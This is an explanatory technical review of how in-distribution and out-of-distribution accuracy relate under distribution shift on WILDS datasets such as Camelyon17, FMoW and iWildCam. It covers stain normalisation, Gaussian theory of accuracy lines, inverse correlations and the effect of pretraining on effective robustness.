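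With 100 examples and two rules that differ by one hundredth of the noise, the chance of picking the right rule is at most 52%, barely better than tossing a coin. The two rules may still differ greatly outside the training range. The proof covers numerical predictions, so it doesn't apply directly to classifying tumour patches, and the limit disappears with enough data. But the paper's experiment on Camelyon17 shows that even a clear difference in ID accuracy can favour the wrong model there.

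### What happens when the colours match

Aguilar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 60,000 patches from the three training hospitals and tested it on 20,000 from the test hospital. They kept the version with the best ID accuracy, without looking at the OOD labels, and repeated everything with five seeds. They then compared the untreated patches with stain-normalised ones.

Stain normalisation estimates how much of each dye is present at every point in an image, then redraws the image with the same amounts but with standard dye colours. To estimate the amounts, it takes the negative logarithm of the brightness, which gives a measure of absorption that rises linearly with the amount of dye. The absorption in the red, green and blue channels is then the sum of each dye's characteristic colour multiplied by its amount. The researchers took the standard colours from a single training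 patch and used no statistics from the test hospital as a whole.

Before normalisation, the average colour of the test hospital's patches was 3.0 standard deviations from that of the training patches, and only 29% of the test patches fell within the region that held 95% of the training patches. After normalisation, the distance was 0.4 standard deviations and 95% of the test patches fell within the region.

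The team tested three other treatments for comparison. The first standardised the mean and spread of each colour channel in every image, without modelling the dyes. The second was random colour augmentation during training. The third, a negative control, applied the same randomly chosen colour change to every patch from every hospital, which altered the colours but kept the differences between hospitals. The table shows averages over the five seeds, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

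| Treatment | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 68.2% ± 4.8 | 0.754 ± 0.059 |
| Stain normalisation | 97.6% | 94.1% ± 0.2 | 0.984 ± 0.001 |
| Standardised colour channels | 97.8% | 94.1% ± 0.3 | 0.987 ± 0.002 |
| Random colour augmentation | 96.8% | 91.4% ± 1.0 | 0.969 ± 0.005 |
| Same colour change everywhere | 98.4% | 57.7% ± 7.0 | 0.631 ± 0.074 |

Stain normalisation raised OOD accuracy by 26 points, compared with an original gap of 30 points between ID and OOD accuracy. Simple standardisation worked just as well, so the details of the dye model don't seem to matter. The benefit comes from adjusting each image separately, which removes most of the difference in colour and brightness between hospitals. The control made things worse, so changing the colours is not enough on its own.

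The two treatments with the highest ID accuracy had by far the lowest OOD accuracy. Untreated patches had the highest ID accuracy of the five, so anyone choosing by ID accuracy would have picked them. Colour probably carries some real information within the training hospitals, and a model that uses it gains about a point of accuracy there.

Changing only the seed can also shift OOD accuracy substantially. Without stain normalisation, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.8 points for OOD accuracy and 0.06 points for ID accuracy. On the probit scale, which allows for accuracies being squeezed together near 100%, the spread was still about eight times as large for OOD accuracy (0.134 against 0.016). With stain normalisation it was less than twice as large (0.018 against 0.011), so the models had differed mainly in how well they handled unfamiliar colours.

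These networks varied widely even though the team had chosen the version of each with the highest ID accuracy. Early stopping on ID data, which greatly improved the fit for Miller and colleagues, therefore does not reliably fix the problem.

### Results from both held-out hospitals

Most studies report results only for the test hospital, but the validation hospital can serve as a second OOD test if nobody uses it for tuning. Siddique and colleagues used it that way. They trained the ResNet-18, a small vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into squares and relates them to one another), and their own model, Evidence Field, which has about 10,000 adjustable parameters compared with the ResNet-18's 11 million. For each model they averaged the predictions of three seeds, so the results don't show variation between seeds. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then AUC.

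| Model | New patients, training hospitals | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.0%, 0.978 | 58.9%, 0.735 | 67.6%, 0.766 |
| Small vision transformer | 89.2%, 0.945 | 76.1%, 0.850 | 67.3%, 0.792 |
| Evidence Field | 93.4%, 0.973 | 84.5%, 0.936 | 86.8%, 0.945 |

The ResNet-18 and the transformer had similar accuracy at the training hospitals and at the test hospital, but they were 17 points apart at the validation hospital. Some of this may be chance, because there were so few patients. Still, it fits the finding that early stopping on the validation hospital did little to stabilize the line at the test hospital.

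Evidence Field and the ResNet-18 had nearly the same AUC at the training hospitals, but Evidence Field's was about 0.2 higher at the validation hospital and 0.18 higher at the test hospital. Part of Evidence Field's calculation compares the colours at each point with the image's average, which resembles the standardisation that worked for Aguilar and colleagues. This may explain its advantage, but the comparison can't prove it, because the models differ in many other ways and the team tried four versions of its own model but only one of each competitor.

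*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for both hospitals. Its method estimates what share of patches contain tumour by combining a network's predictions with a small number of labels. The network, a standard DenseNet-121, had 96.6% ID accuracy but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. Its predictions put the tumour share at 34% on average, when the true share was 50%.

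The ResNet-18 of Siddique and colleagues also missed many tumour patches. It correctly classified only 25% of them at the validation hospital and 45% at the test hospital, but more than 90% of the normal patches at both. An unfamiliar stain could cause this by reducing all of a model's scores, so that many tumour patches fall below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off would then help, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem. AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, fell too, so the model had also become worse at ranking tumour patches above normal ones. The same network missed a third of the tumour patches from new patients at the training hospitals, so the change of hospital doesn't explain every miss.

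### How much of the scatter is due to colour?

For a ResNet-18 at the test hospital, colour and brightness account for most of the lost accuracy and most of the variation between seeds. Their share could be smaller at other hospitals, because Koh and colleagues chose this one for looking the most different from the rest.

The scatter between architectures prevents a line, but the evidence about its cause is less complete. It comes mainly from Miller and colleagues' use of colour augmentation. With accuracies averaged over seeds, the line left 61% of the variation in OOD accuracy unexplained without augmentation and only 5% with it. Colour is therefore probably the main reason architectures with the same ID accuracy differ so much in accuracy at the new hospital. However, the augmented models covered only the upper part of the accuracy range. A more direct test would be to train many architectures,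 including weak ones, on stain-normalised patches. Aguilar and colleagues used only one architecture, so their results can't show whether a line would appear.

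## Why would a line appear at all, and what breaks it?

A line appears when a shift affects all models in nearly the same way, so that models with equal ID accuracy also have nearly equal OOD accuracy. It breaks when models with equal ID accuracy depend to different degrees on whatever has changed. Several papers prove versions of this for simplified data, but researchers have tested few of the explanations on WILDS. The theory also shows how pretraining could put a model above the line, and how a model can rise above it by guessing more often.

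### What the classical bounds allow

Classical theory limits how much a model's accuracy can change under a shift. Miller and colleagues give the typical form:

|acc_ID(*f*) − acc_OOD(*f*)| ≤ *D*.

Here *D* is a distance between the two distributions. One common choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event.

A bound like this limits models to a band around the diagonal but doesn't predict a line within it. On FMoW-WILDS, a typical model with 60% ID accuracy scores about 53% OOD, so a valid bound must allow a difference of at least 7 points in either direction. That permits any OOD accuracy from 53% to 67%, but actual models cluster tightly at the bottom of that range. The bound is only precise when *D* is close to zero, and then it predicts almost no drop.

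For photographs, the total variation distance *D* is often too large to be useful. In iWildCam-WILDS, for example, the probability that a picture shows the background of one of the training cameras is close to 1 for pictures from those cameras and close to 0 for pictures from new ones. *D* is therefore close to 1, and the bound rules out almost nothing.

### A case with a nearly exact line

Miller and colleagues therefore looked for a simple setting in which a line does follow. Their setting has two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Each example *x* is a list of *d* numbers that follow a normal distribution, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other, with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by its weights θ, adds them up and predicts the sign of the sum, θ·*x*.

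The classifier is right when *y*(θ·*x*) is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so

acc_ID = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

The shift then changes the mean and the spread to

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

An α below 1 brings the two classes closer together, and a γ above 1 spreads each of them out. Δ is a random direction of length 1, and β sets how far the class means move along it. Putting the new values into the accuracy formula and applying the probit transform gives

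Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ).

The term with α/γ is a straight line, and it is the same for every classifier. Only the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ differs from one classifier to another. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, and the cosine is typically about 1/√*d*. The theorem makes this precise: with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line is at most

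(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / *d*).

Miller and colleagues ran a simulation with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and *d* = 100,000. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, a classifier is at most about 0.004 from the line on the probit scale. An ID accuracy of 90% is 1.282 on that scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.897, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of Φ(0.897) = 81.5%, and the bound allows a deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. For 1,000 classifiers at once, the bound rises to 0.007. With 100 dimensions instead of 100,000, it would be 0.136 for a single classifier, and the OOD accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 85%.

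In the simulation, two kinds of linear classifier followed the predicted line. So did nearest-neighbour classifiers and models built on random features, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem doesn't fully describe the lines on real data. Its line always maps 50% ID accuracy to 50% OOD accuracy, but the line Baek and colleagues published for FMoW-WILDS maps 50% to about 43.5%. The theorem shows how very different classifiers can fall on one line, but not why a dataset has its particular line.

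### Three ways to lose the line

The result depends on Δ being independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knew the weights pointed Δ directly against them, the cosine would be −1, and the classifier with 90% ID accuracy would score 65% OOD instead of 81.5%. Other classifiers with the same ID accuracy could lose much less, depending on the angle between their weights and Δ. Even without an adversary, a natural shift can happen to change a feature that models use. This seems to be true of stain colour in Camelyon17-WILDS, where the shift is between hospitals.

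Pretraining can also break the independence in a way that raises OOD accuracy. If the outside data contain information about Δ, the pretrained classifier's weights may partly align with it. Suppose their cosine with Δ is 0.3 and ID accuracy is still 90%. OOD accuracy is then 85.2%, which is 3.7 points above the line. Merely ignoring Δ would not put a model above the line in this setting, because the other classifiers hardly respond to it either. On the hospital data, where many networks respond strongly to colour, ignoring the change could help a great deal.

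Finally, the shift can change the shape of the data's covariance, which describes how much each feature varies and how features vary together. Let *s*² be the variance of a classifier's weighted sum within one class. Its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / *s*). If the shift adds independent noise of variance *t*² to every number, OOD accuracy becomes

Φ( θ·μ / √(*s*² + *t*²‖θ‖²) ).

How much accuracy a classifier loses to the noise now depends on its weights. For example, one classifier might use a faint cue, with class means at ±0.128 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while another uses a cue whose means and standard deviation are ten times as large. Both have 90% ID accuracy. With added noise of standard deviation 0.5, the first scores 60% and the second 87%. If the shift had instead multiplied the whole covariance by one constant, both would have lost the same amount of accuracy and a line would remain.

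Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 by adding two kinds of noise of similar strength to the test pictures. R² was 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel and 0.93 when it had the same covariance as the pictures. This is good evidence that covariance matters for noise, but they could not fully explain why some other alterations, such as artificial fog, leave a tight line. They did not run the covariance test on WILDS.

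### Models that get the same images right

The Gaussian setting requires strong assumptions about the data. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) start instead from the observation that image classifiers tend to get the same images right, and their explanation has two conditions.

One possible reason for a line is that better models dominate weaker ones, meaning that the weaker model gets few images right that the better one gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, such images made up less than 9% of the test set for every pair, and less than 5% for 76% of pairs.

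The other condition is that the models' patterns of right and wrong answers are similar on the two distributions. For any three models, the share of images with a given pattern, such as "A and B right, C wrong", must not change too much. The patterns in which all three are right or all three are wrong don't count, because changes in them raise or lower all three models' accuracy together. Between ImageNet and its remake, every pattern's share stayed between 0.69 times its ImageNet value minus 0.5 points and 1.38 times its ImageNet value plus 0.8 points.

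To see why this produces a line, suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. The 70% model gets an extra 10% of the images right, and the 80% model gets another 10% right. If the shift changes the size of these two groups by similar factors, the gaps in accuracy between the models stay roughly equal, so the three points stay roughly in line.

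Neither condition alone guarantees a line. If dominance holds but the slices change freely, the three models could score 50%, 90% and 90% on the new data, which puts the middle one 20 points off the line through the other two. If the distributions are as close as ImageNet and its remake but the models make mistakes independently, the scores could be 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points off. With perfect dominance and the same closeness, the middle model can be at most 5.5 points off.

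The actual fit is much tighter than these limits. On ImageNet, a line in plain percentages missed the worst-fitting model by 4.4 points, while a probit line missed it by only 1 point. Mania and Sra also found that two straight segments in plain percentages fit almost as well as the probit line (R² of 0.997 against 0.998), so the probit curve may be one convenient description of a gently bending trend.

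Mania and Sra's account suggests that a model could gain effective robustness by correctly classifying different images from those earlier models get right, or by doing well on kinds of images that are much more common in the new data. They guessed that CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, was above the line on the ImageNet remake because it was unlike earlier models, but they left the analysis to future work. They also didn't know why ordinary models are so similar to each other.

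They checked their conditions only on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but the published accuracies on Camelyon17-WILDS show that the closeness condition fails there. Two of the networks with about 95% ID accuracy scored very differently at the new hospital, one about 95% and the other about 50%. Images that only the better network gets right can make up at most about 5% of the ID test set, because the other network gets only about 5% of that set wrong. At the new hospital, such images make up at least 45%. The limits that held for ImageNet would keep that share below 9%.

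### When a better ID score means a worse OOD score

Some theories predict an inverse line, on which the models with the best ID accuracy have the worst OOD accuracy. The invented tumour classifiers from the hospital data, which put weight *a* on shape and *b* on colour, show how this can happen. Suppose colour keeps a fraction *r* of its strength at the new hospital. A negative *r* means colour points to the wrong class. OOD accuracy is then Φ(1.33(*a* + *rb*)). The table compares a model that uses only shape, which has 91% ID accuracy, with one that weights both cues equally, which has 97%.

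| Colour at the new hospital | OOD accuracy, shape only | OOD accuracy, both cues |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength (*r* = 1) | 91% | 97% |
| Half strength (*r* = 0.5) | 91% | 92% |
| Quarter strength (*r* = 0.25) | 91% | 88% |
| No information (*r* = 0) | 91% | 83% |
| Reversed (*r* = −1) | 91% | 50% |

The same two models give a positive relation in the top two rows and an inverse one in the others. The relation switches when colour has about 41% of its strength left, so a cue can do harm without reversing. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes a similar condition, in which a strong positive correlation disappears when non-causal cues reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

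Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that models rely on such spurious cues. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. They conclude that a benchmark with a line is misspecified as a test of whether models avoid spurious cues, because models that use every available cue still do well on it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis, so a model that had learned to look for the tube could miss untreated patients.

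Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, including some from WILDS, and found that most still show a line. The audit tests their conditions indirectly, since a line implies that the conditions don't hold. A missing line isn't enough to make a dataset a good test of robustness, because it can have other causes. The first version of iWildCam-WILDS had almost no line because near-copies distorted the ID scores, which has nothing to do with spurious cues. An overall line can also hide failures in parts of the data. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds large subsets of two WILDS datasets with inverse lines.

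*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) links these patterns to the size of the shift. A small shift leaves most cues intact, a larger one makes more of them misleading, and an extreme one leaves few useful cues to learn. Size in this sense is not the same as the drop in accuracy. In the Gaussian setting with α = 0.2, for example, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy would have 60% OOD accuracy, but every classifier would still lie close to the line.

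### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how an inverse line can also arise when training data combines wrong labels with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the task. A model that fits every training label has to memorise the wrong ones. The features that indicate the true class can't help with that, so the model puts weight on nuisance features. This may barely lower ID accuracy, but it makes the model vulnerable to shifts that change those features. A larger training set can make this worse because it contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

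Their theorem covers linear classifiers and shifts that change only the nuisance features. Suppose the classifier gives weight to *k* nuisance features, with sizes between τ and *M*. Let κ be the average amount by which the shift pushes these features against the classifier, *c* the largest score that it gives to any positive example before the shift, and σ the random spread of the shift. If *c* is at most τκ*k*, the chance that an example it had labelled positive changes sides is at least

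1 − exp( −*k*(τκ − *c*/*k*)² / (2σ²*M*²) ).

With τ = *M* = 0.1, κ = 0.5, *c* = 1 and σ = 1, this minimum rises from 12% for 25 nuisance features to 89% for 50, so small weights on many irrelevant features can add up to a large loss.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on FMoW-CS, a version of the satellite data in which the region is artificially correlated with the label, and corrupted each training label with probability 0.5. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks from ImageNet weights and used the original FMoW-WILDS test set as OOD data. Among networks that fitted all the corrupted labels, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive without the corruption, and positive but weaker when early stopping or other limits kept networks from fitting all the wrong labels.

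The experiment shows that this combination can reverse the relation on real satellite images, but the team had to add both the regional correlation and a lot of label noise, so the result doesn't conflict with the tight line on the ordinary dataset. Wrong labels occur naturally in iWildCam-WILDS, but Miller and colleagues filtered only the test data, so their results can't show whether memorising wrong training labels adds to the scatter.

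### How guessing can produce effective robustness

A model can also rise above a probit line by becoming less accurate. Suppose a program uses a model's answer half the time and otherwise picks a class at random. If the model's accuracy is *p* and random guessing has accuracy *g*, the program's accuracy is (*p* + *g*)/2. On a graph in plain percentages, the program's point is halfway along the straight path from the model's point to (*g*, *g*). A probit line is curved on this graph and can pass below that path, which leaves the program above the line.

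The table shows this for the published FMoW-WILDS line (62 classes) and for the Gaussian line with slope 0.7 (two classes). Each starting model is invented and lies exactly on its line.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW line, original | 60.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% | 0 |
| FMoW line, half guesses | 30.8% | 27.4% | 26.1% | 1.3 |
| Gaussian line, original | 99.0% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 0 |
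| Gaussian line, half guesses | 74.5% | 72.4% | 67.8% | 4.6 |

Guessing cuts OOD accuracy by more than 20 points in both cases, yet effective robustness is still positive. On FMoW-WILDS it is small, but it exceeds the one-point precision that Miller and colleagues conjecture for the line. The effect depends on the line's shape. With two equally common classes and a probit line that passes through 50% on both axes, guessing produces positive effective robustness if the slope is below 1 and negative effective robustness if it is above 1.

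A weak zero-shot model may behave like a good model mixed with random guesses if it recognises some classes well and does little better than chance on the rest. A small gain over the trend line at low ID accuracy is therefore weak evidence that pretraining has taught the model something useful about the shift. The evidence is stronger if the model's OOD accuracy also exceeds that of the best baseline models, because mixing in random guesses can't raise the accuracy of a model that is already better than chance.

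## Does pretraining lift fine-tuned models above the line?

ImageNet pretraining raises the scores of fine-tuned models on both FMoW-WILDS and iWildCam-WILDS, but it lifts them above the line of models trained from scratch only on iWildCam-WILDS. This lift doesn't depend on pictures of animals, and it appears with as few as 25,000 pretraining images. Fine-tuned CLIP models, which were pretrained on 400 million images, fall on the same line as fine-tuned ImageNet models, so they are effectively robust compared with models trained from scratch but not compared with ImageNet-pretrained ones.

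One proposed explanation is that pretraining helps models handle unfamiliar kinds of images but doesn't correct biases in the training data. This fits the results on iWildCam-WILDS well, but those on FMoW-WILDS only partly.

### ImageNet pretraining on the two datasets

Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. On FMoW-WILDS, the fine-tuned networks scored higher on both the ID and OOD tests but stayed on the same line as the networks trained from scratch, whether the team used average or worst-region accuracy on either axis. ImageNet pretraining therefore moved models along the line, as a larger training set of satellite images does.

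On iWildCam-WILDS, the fine-tuned networks formed a separate, higher line. At the same macro F1 on familiar cameras, a fine-tuned network tends to do better on new cameras than one trained from scratch. Random guessing can't explain this advantage, because the fine-tuned networks also had higher scores overall. The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance, because each group has more than 60 models.

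The team conjectures that pretraining may help on iWildCam-WILDS because ImageNet shows things from many angles, whereas the dataset's training cameras are fixed and offer only a limited set. A network that has learned to recognise objects from any angle may cope better when a new camera looks down from a tree or along a path. The same ability would be of little use on FMoW-WILDS, because satellites always look from above. Lighting, pose and background could play a similar part.

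A simulation by the same team shows that outside data can shift the trend line. In a Gaussian setting, they added 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution that resembled the OOD one. The models trained with each amount roughly followed their own line, with higher OOD accuracy but lower ID accuracy. Pretraining raised both accuracies on iWildCam-WILDS, so the simulation matches only part of that result.

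### Weight decay raises the line but not the best scores

Weight decay tends to lift the fine-tuned wildlife models, but the uncertainty in macro F1 was too large to tell whether it does the same for models trained from scratch.

The Gaussian setting suggests a possible reason. In that setting, added noise does the most harm to classifiers that rely on faint cues. Such cues need large weights to affect the answer, and weight decay keeps weights small. Miller and colleagues simulated this kind of shift and found that the linear classifiers that did well on the noisy data had a stronger weight penalty. They did not check whether the wildlife networks behave the same way.

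The models that scored best on both the familiar and the new cameras used no weight decay, so they are the better choice for new cameras despite their lower effective robustness.

### What the pretraining images need to contain

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, studied which properties of ImageNet produce the lift on iWildCam-WILDS. They pretrained several standard network architectures on altered versions of ImageNet and other image collections, then fine-tuned them on the wildlife photographs. They fitted a line for each pretraining set and compared it with the two lines of Miller and colleagues, which they had reproduced.

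| Pretraining data | Line after fine-tuning on iWildCam-WILDS |
|---|---|
| 5,000 images | About the same as from scratch |
| 25,000 images | Clearly above from scratch, below full ImageNet |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly below full ImageNet |
| ImageNet, merged into 85 or 37 classes | No further loss |
| ImageNet, merged into 17 classes | A further noticeable loss |
| ImageNet, merged into 5 classes | Still well above from scratch |
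| ImageNet objects only, or animals only | The same for both |
| iNaturalist (579,000 photographs of living things) | About the same as full ImageNet |
| Fractal images, as many as in ImageNet | Well below ImageNet, above from scratch |
| 150,000 generated images | About the same as 150,000 real ones |
| 1.2 million generated images | Slightly below ImageNet |

The amount of data mattered most, though even 25,000 images is only about a fifth the size of the wildlife training set. These results hardly test the viewpoint conjecture, because 5,000 images is only five per class, which would show few angles but is also too few for learning most other useful features.

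Training on coarse labels hurts only slightly, which fits the conjecture. A network can learn to ignore viewpoint by giving the front and side views of a dog the same label, and it doesn't matter much whether that label is the breed or just "animal".

The comparison of objects and animals fits too, since furniture and vehicles, like animals, appear from many angles. It counts against the simpler explanation that ImageNet helps because it contains hundreds of animal classes. The two sets had about 600,000 images each, and pretraining on animals gave slightly higher scores than pretraining on objects but no greater effective robustness. Some object pictures do contain animals, but of 20,000 ImageNet images that experts had relabelled, only 1.1% had both an animal and an object label.

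iNaturalist points the same way. Its photographs are closer in content to the wildlife task, and experts identified the species, yet it gave no more effective robustness than ImageNet. This is what one would expect if the benefit came from a general skill such as recognising things from different angles, provided that both collections teach it.

Ramanujan and colleagues also varied the diversity of the images while keeping the number of images fixed. With either 60,000 or 300,000 images, it made no difference whether they used more classes or more images per class. It also didn't matter whether a broad class such as "bird" contained four kinds of bird or twelve. The viewpoint conjecture is based on the idea that ImageNet is diverse, and these results show that one form of diversity, the variety of things pictured, has little effect. They don't show whether the variety of camera angles matters,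 because the team didn't control that.

The fractal images are the strongest evidence that viewpoint isn't the whole explanation. They are abstract mathematical patterns, so a network can't learn from them what an animal looks like from another angle, but pretraining on them still put models above the from-scratch line. Photographs helped much more, and that extra benefit could come from learning about viewpoint, lighting, texture or background.

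The generated images came from Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text descriptions. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that they fell behind at 1.2 million images because the generated objects tend to be centred and uncluttered, so additional images bring less variety. This would give the conjecture some indirect support, since it implies that how a scene is framed begins to matter once there is plenty of data. A direct test would compare two pretraining sets that show the same objects, one from a few fixed angles and the other from many.

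### Fine-tuned CLIP models and the choice of baseline

Ramanujan and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP models on iWildCam-WILDS. Some were pretrained on 15 million captioned images, and others were OpenAI's original models, pretrained on 400 million. All fell on the same line as the ImageNet-pretrained models, and changing CLIP's pretraining data only moved them along it. Increasing the pretraining data from 5,000 images to the size of ImageNet had raised the line, but the effect seems to level off after that.

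Whether fine-tuned CLIP models show effective robustness therefore depends on the baseline models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fine-tuned CLIP model has a macro F1 of 45 on the familiar cameras and 33 on the new ones. If the from-scratch line predicts 27 for the new cameras and the ImageNet line predicts 33, the model's effective robustness is 6 points relative to the from-scratch line and zero relative to the ImageNet line.

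The first number measures the benefit of pretraining in general, and the second measures how much more CLIP's pretraining helps than ImageNet's. CLIP would not stand out above a line fitted to models that start from ImageNet weights, as the standard WILDS baselines do.

The from-scratch line is loose, and it may also have to be extended beyond its data, because the best pretrained models score higher than the models used to fit it. Ramanujan and colleagues reduced this problem in their own comparisons by testing networks after different numbers of passes through the wildlife data, which gave them pretrained models with a wide range of scores.

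In those tests, the fine-tuned models' distance from the ImageNet line fluctuated around zero throughout fine-tuning, with no trend. By contrast, Andreassen and colleagues had found elsewhere that pretrained models' effective robustness peaked midway through fine-tuning and then disappeared.

The choice of score may also matter, since Baek and colleagues found no separate line for pretrained models when they used plain accuracy. Both findings could be true if pretraining mainly helped with rare species at new cameras, but this is a guess, and the loose fits could also explain the disagreement.

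### Unfamiliar images and biased training data

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) offers a more general account of when pretraining helps. It first compares 78 models trained on ImageNet alone with 55 that were pretrained and then fine-tuned. The largest pretrained model had a billion weights and had learned from two billion captioned images. Some of the pretrained models were far above the line on a variant of ImageNet made up of sketches, but none was more than 1.8 points above it on a remake of ImageNet.

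They explain this by distinguishing two reasons a model can fail after a shift. It may have to extrapolate to images unlike any in its training set, such as night photographs when it has seen only daytime ones. Or the training set may be biased. If most cats in it are indoors and most dogs outdoors, a model may learn to tell them apart by the setting, then fail when more dogs are indoors, even though it has seen indoor dogs before. They argue that pretraining can help with extrapolation but not with bias.

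They prove this for a simple case, logistic regression, a linear classifier trained by gradually reducing its error. Suppose the training inputs vary in only some of the possible directions, and that the training error has a minimum. Training from initial weights *w*₀ then ends at

*w* = *w*\* + *P w*₀.

Here *w*\* depends only on the training data, and *P w*₀ is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to every training input. Each training step changes the weights by a combination of training inputs, so it can't alter this part.

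Suppose a classifier uses two features, shape and glare, and glare is 0 in every training image. Training sets the shape weight to 2 and never changes the glare weight. One classifier starts with a random glare weight of −1.5 and another with a pretrained glare weight of 0.1. They agree on every image without glare. On a new image of the positive class with shape 1 and glare 2, the randomly initialized classifier computes 2 − 3 = −1 and is wrong, while the pretrained one computes 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 and is right.

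If glare had varied in the training images and correlated with the label, training would have determined both weights, and pretraining would have made no difference. The theorem covers only linear classifiers trained to minimum error. A deep network can fit the same training data in many ways, so its initial weights could also affect its predictions on images like those it was trained on.

To see whether the idea holds for deep networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four artificial shifts from ImageNet, only two of which required extrapolation. They fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained model, and compared them with a vision transformer that they trained from scratch and tested at different stages of training.

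| Shift | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random one | Random tints | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 of the classes are rare | The other 500 are rare | Close to zero |
| New tint | No tint | Random tints | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

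The boundary between the two kinds of shift isn't sharp. When 90% of the training images had the tint assigned to their class, the pretrained models did gain some effective robustness. Random tints were then so rare in training that they were almost new.

The team also tested natural shifts. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted dataset, then used it to separate the shifted pictures that could pass for ImageNet from those that couldn't. For sketches, and for a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar-looking pictures, even after the team adjusted for those pictures being harder. However, only 162 sketches and 588 renditions looked familiar enough to compare against. On the ImageNet remake, pretraining helped little with either group, perhaps because its pictures are harder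 but not really different in kind.

Another experiment shows how bias can be treated separately. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so models trained to recognise blond hair do badly on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave it very little effective robustness, but fine-tuning it on just 64 pictures, half of them copies of the other half with the hair colour changed, gave it high accuracy and high effective robustness. All 64 pictures showed women, and pretraining helped the model apply what it had learned to men.

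### How well this explains FMoW and iWildCam

iWildCam-WILDS fits the account. New cameras bring backgrounds and angles that the training pictures don't contain, so models must extrapolate, and pretraining does lift them above the from-scratch line. Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test this dataset themselves.

FMoW-WILDS combines regional imbalance with a shift over time, since its test images come from later years than its training images. In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) count 34,816 training images from Europe and only 1,582 from Africa. Pretraining shouldn't fix this kind of bias. But ImageNet pretraining also didn't lift models above the line on average accuracy, which depends much less on Africa.

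Two explanations would reconcile this with the account. Later satellite images may look so much like earlier ones that models hardly need to extrapolate, or they may differ in ways that pretraining on ImageNet's photographs doesn't prepare models for, which is close to the viewpoint conjecture. Because the account fits both, the missing lift is only weak evidence for it. A better test would separate the familiar-looking satellite images from the unfamiliar ones, as the team did for sketches.

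Cohen-Wang and colleagues found some effective robustness on FMoW-WILDS, in worst-region accuracy, when they fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50. This seems to conflict with the result of Miller and colleagues, but they used ImageNet pretraining rather than CLIP. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also trained a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole network, and their baseline was 100 ResNet-50s trained from scratch on different amounts of data. Models that similar may scatter less around their line, which would make a small amount of effective robustness easier to detect. CLIP's ResNet-50 also differs from the standard design, so the effective robustness may not be due to pretraining alone.

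In the same experiment, the team tried to correct the regional bias by retraining only the network's last layer, giving every region equal weight. This also produced some effective robustness, and combining it with pretraining produced more. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, as one would expect if they address different problems. But the retraining used the OOD validation images, which date from 2013 to 2016, so it may have helped with the later years as well as with the regional imbalance.

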